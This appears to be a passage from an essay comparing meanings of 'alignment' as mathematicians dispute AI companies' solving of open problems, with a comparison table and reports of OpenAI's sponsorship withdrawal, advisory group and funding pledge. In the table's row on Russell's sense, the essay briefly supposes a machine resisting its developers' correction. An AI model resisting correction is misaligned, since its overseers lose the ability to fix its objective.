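The signatories used "misalignment" for companies' goals and for the gap between what AI produces and what the work was meant to achieve. In this they are close to the Rome participants, who wanted research to serve a purpose outside itself. Their description of a proxy that comes to work against its goal is much closer to Russell.

| | What should be aligned | With what | Who can correct it |
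|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible research and innovation | Research and innovation | Society's values, needs and expectations | Funders, and voters through their governments |
| Aligning Research to Impact Autism | Research on autism | The needs of autistic people | The people who fund and run the programme |
| The Fields medallists' statement | AI companies' work on mathematics | Mathematicians' goal of understanding | The companies, and partly mathematicians |
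| AI alignment in Russell's 2014 sense | A machine's objective | Human values | Its developers, if they notice in time and the machine doesn't resist |

An AI system that solves the Navier–Stokes problem because OpenAI asked it to is doing what its operator wants, so it is aligned in Christiano's sense. Retraining it to follow instructions better would not help the mathematicians. They need the company to ask for something else, and they can't cut off its funding as a public research council could.

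Mathematicians have had some influence. OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at the California Institute of Technology after mathematicians there objected in an open letter, according to 澎湃新闻's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助*. They had complained that companies announce solutions and leave mathematicians to check and repair them without pay or credit. On 21 September, the company introduced an independent group of advisers to guide how it reviews and communicates its results, as described in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. By then, its new model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. Advice on announcing solutions is useful, but it comes after the company has decided to look for them.

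In October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as its partners. OpenAI's $5 million would come to about $7,000 for each of the 719 manuscripts then in its collection of AI mathematics, perhaps a month of one mathematician's time. The Association for Human Mathematics, which critics of the companies had launched in September, objected, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" (quoted in Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation*, 2026).

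Collingridge's advice is hard to apply here, because a company can delay publishing a solution but can't take it back once it's published. Gans replied that people can still work on a solved problem as if nobody had solved it, though he admitted that they seldom have the self-control. Delaying publication also hurts anyone who needs the theorem.

Litt thought the basic issue was the technology, not the companies' behavior, so mathematicians would have to change their own institutions even if every company did as they asked. Almost every doctoral thesis in mathematics has a main theorem, which examiners treat as evidence that the student has learned to think. A university that wants students to understand the mathematics could instead ask them to explain the theorem, whoever or whatever proved it.
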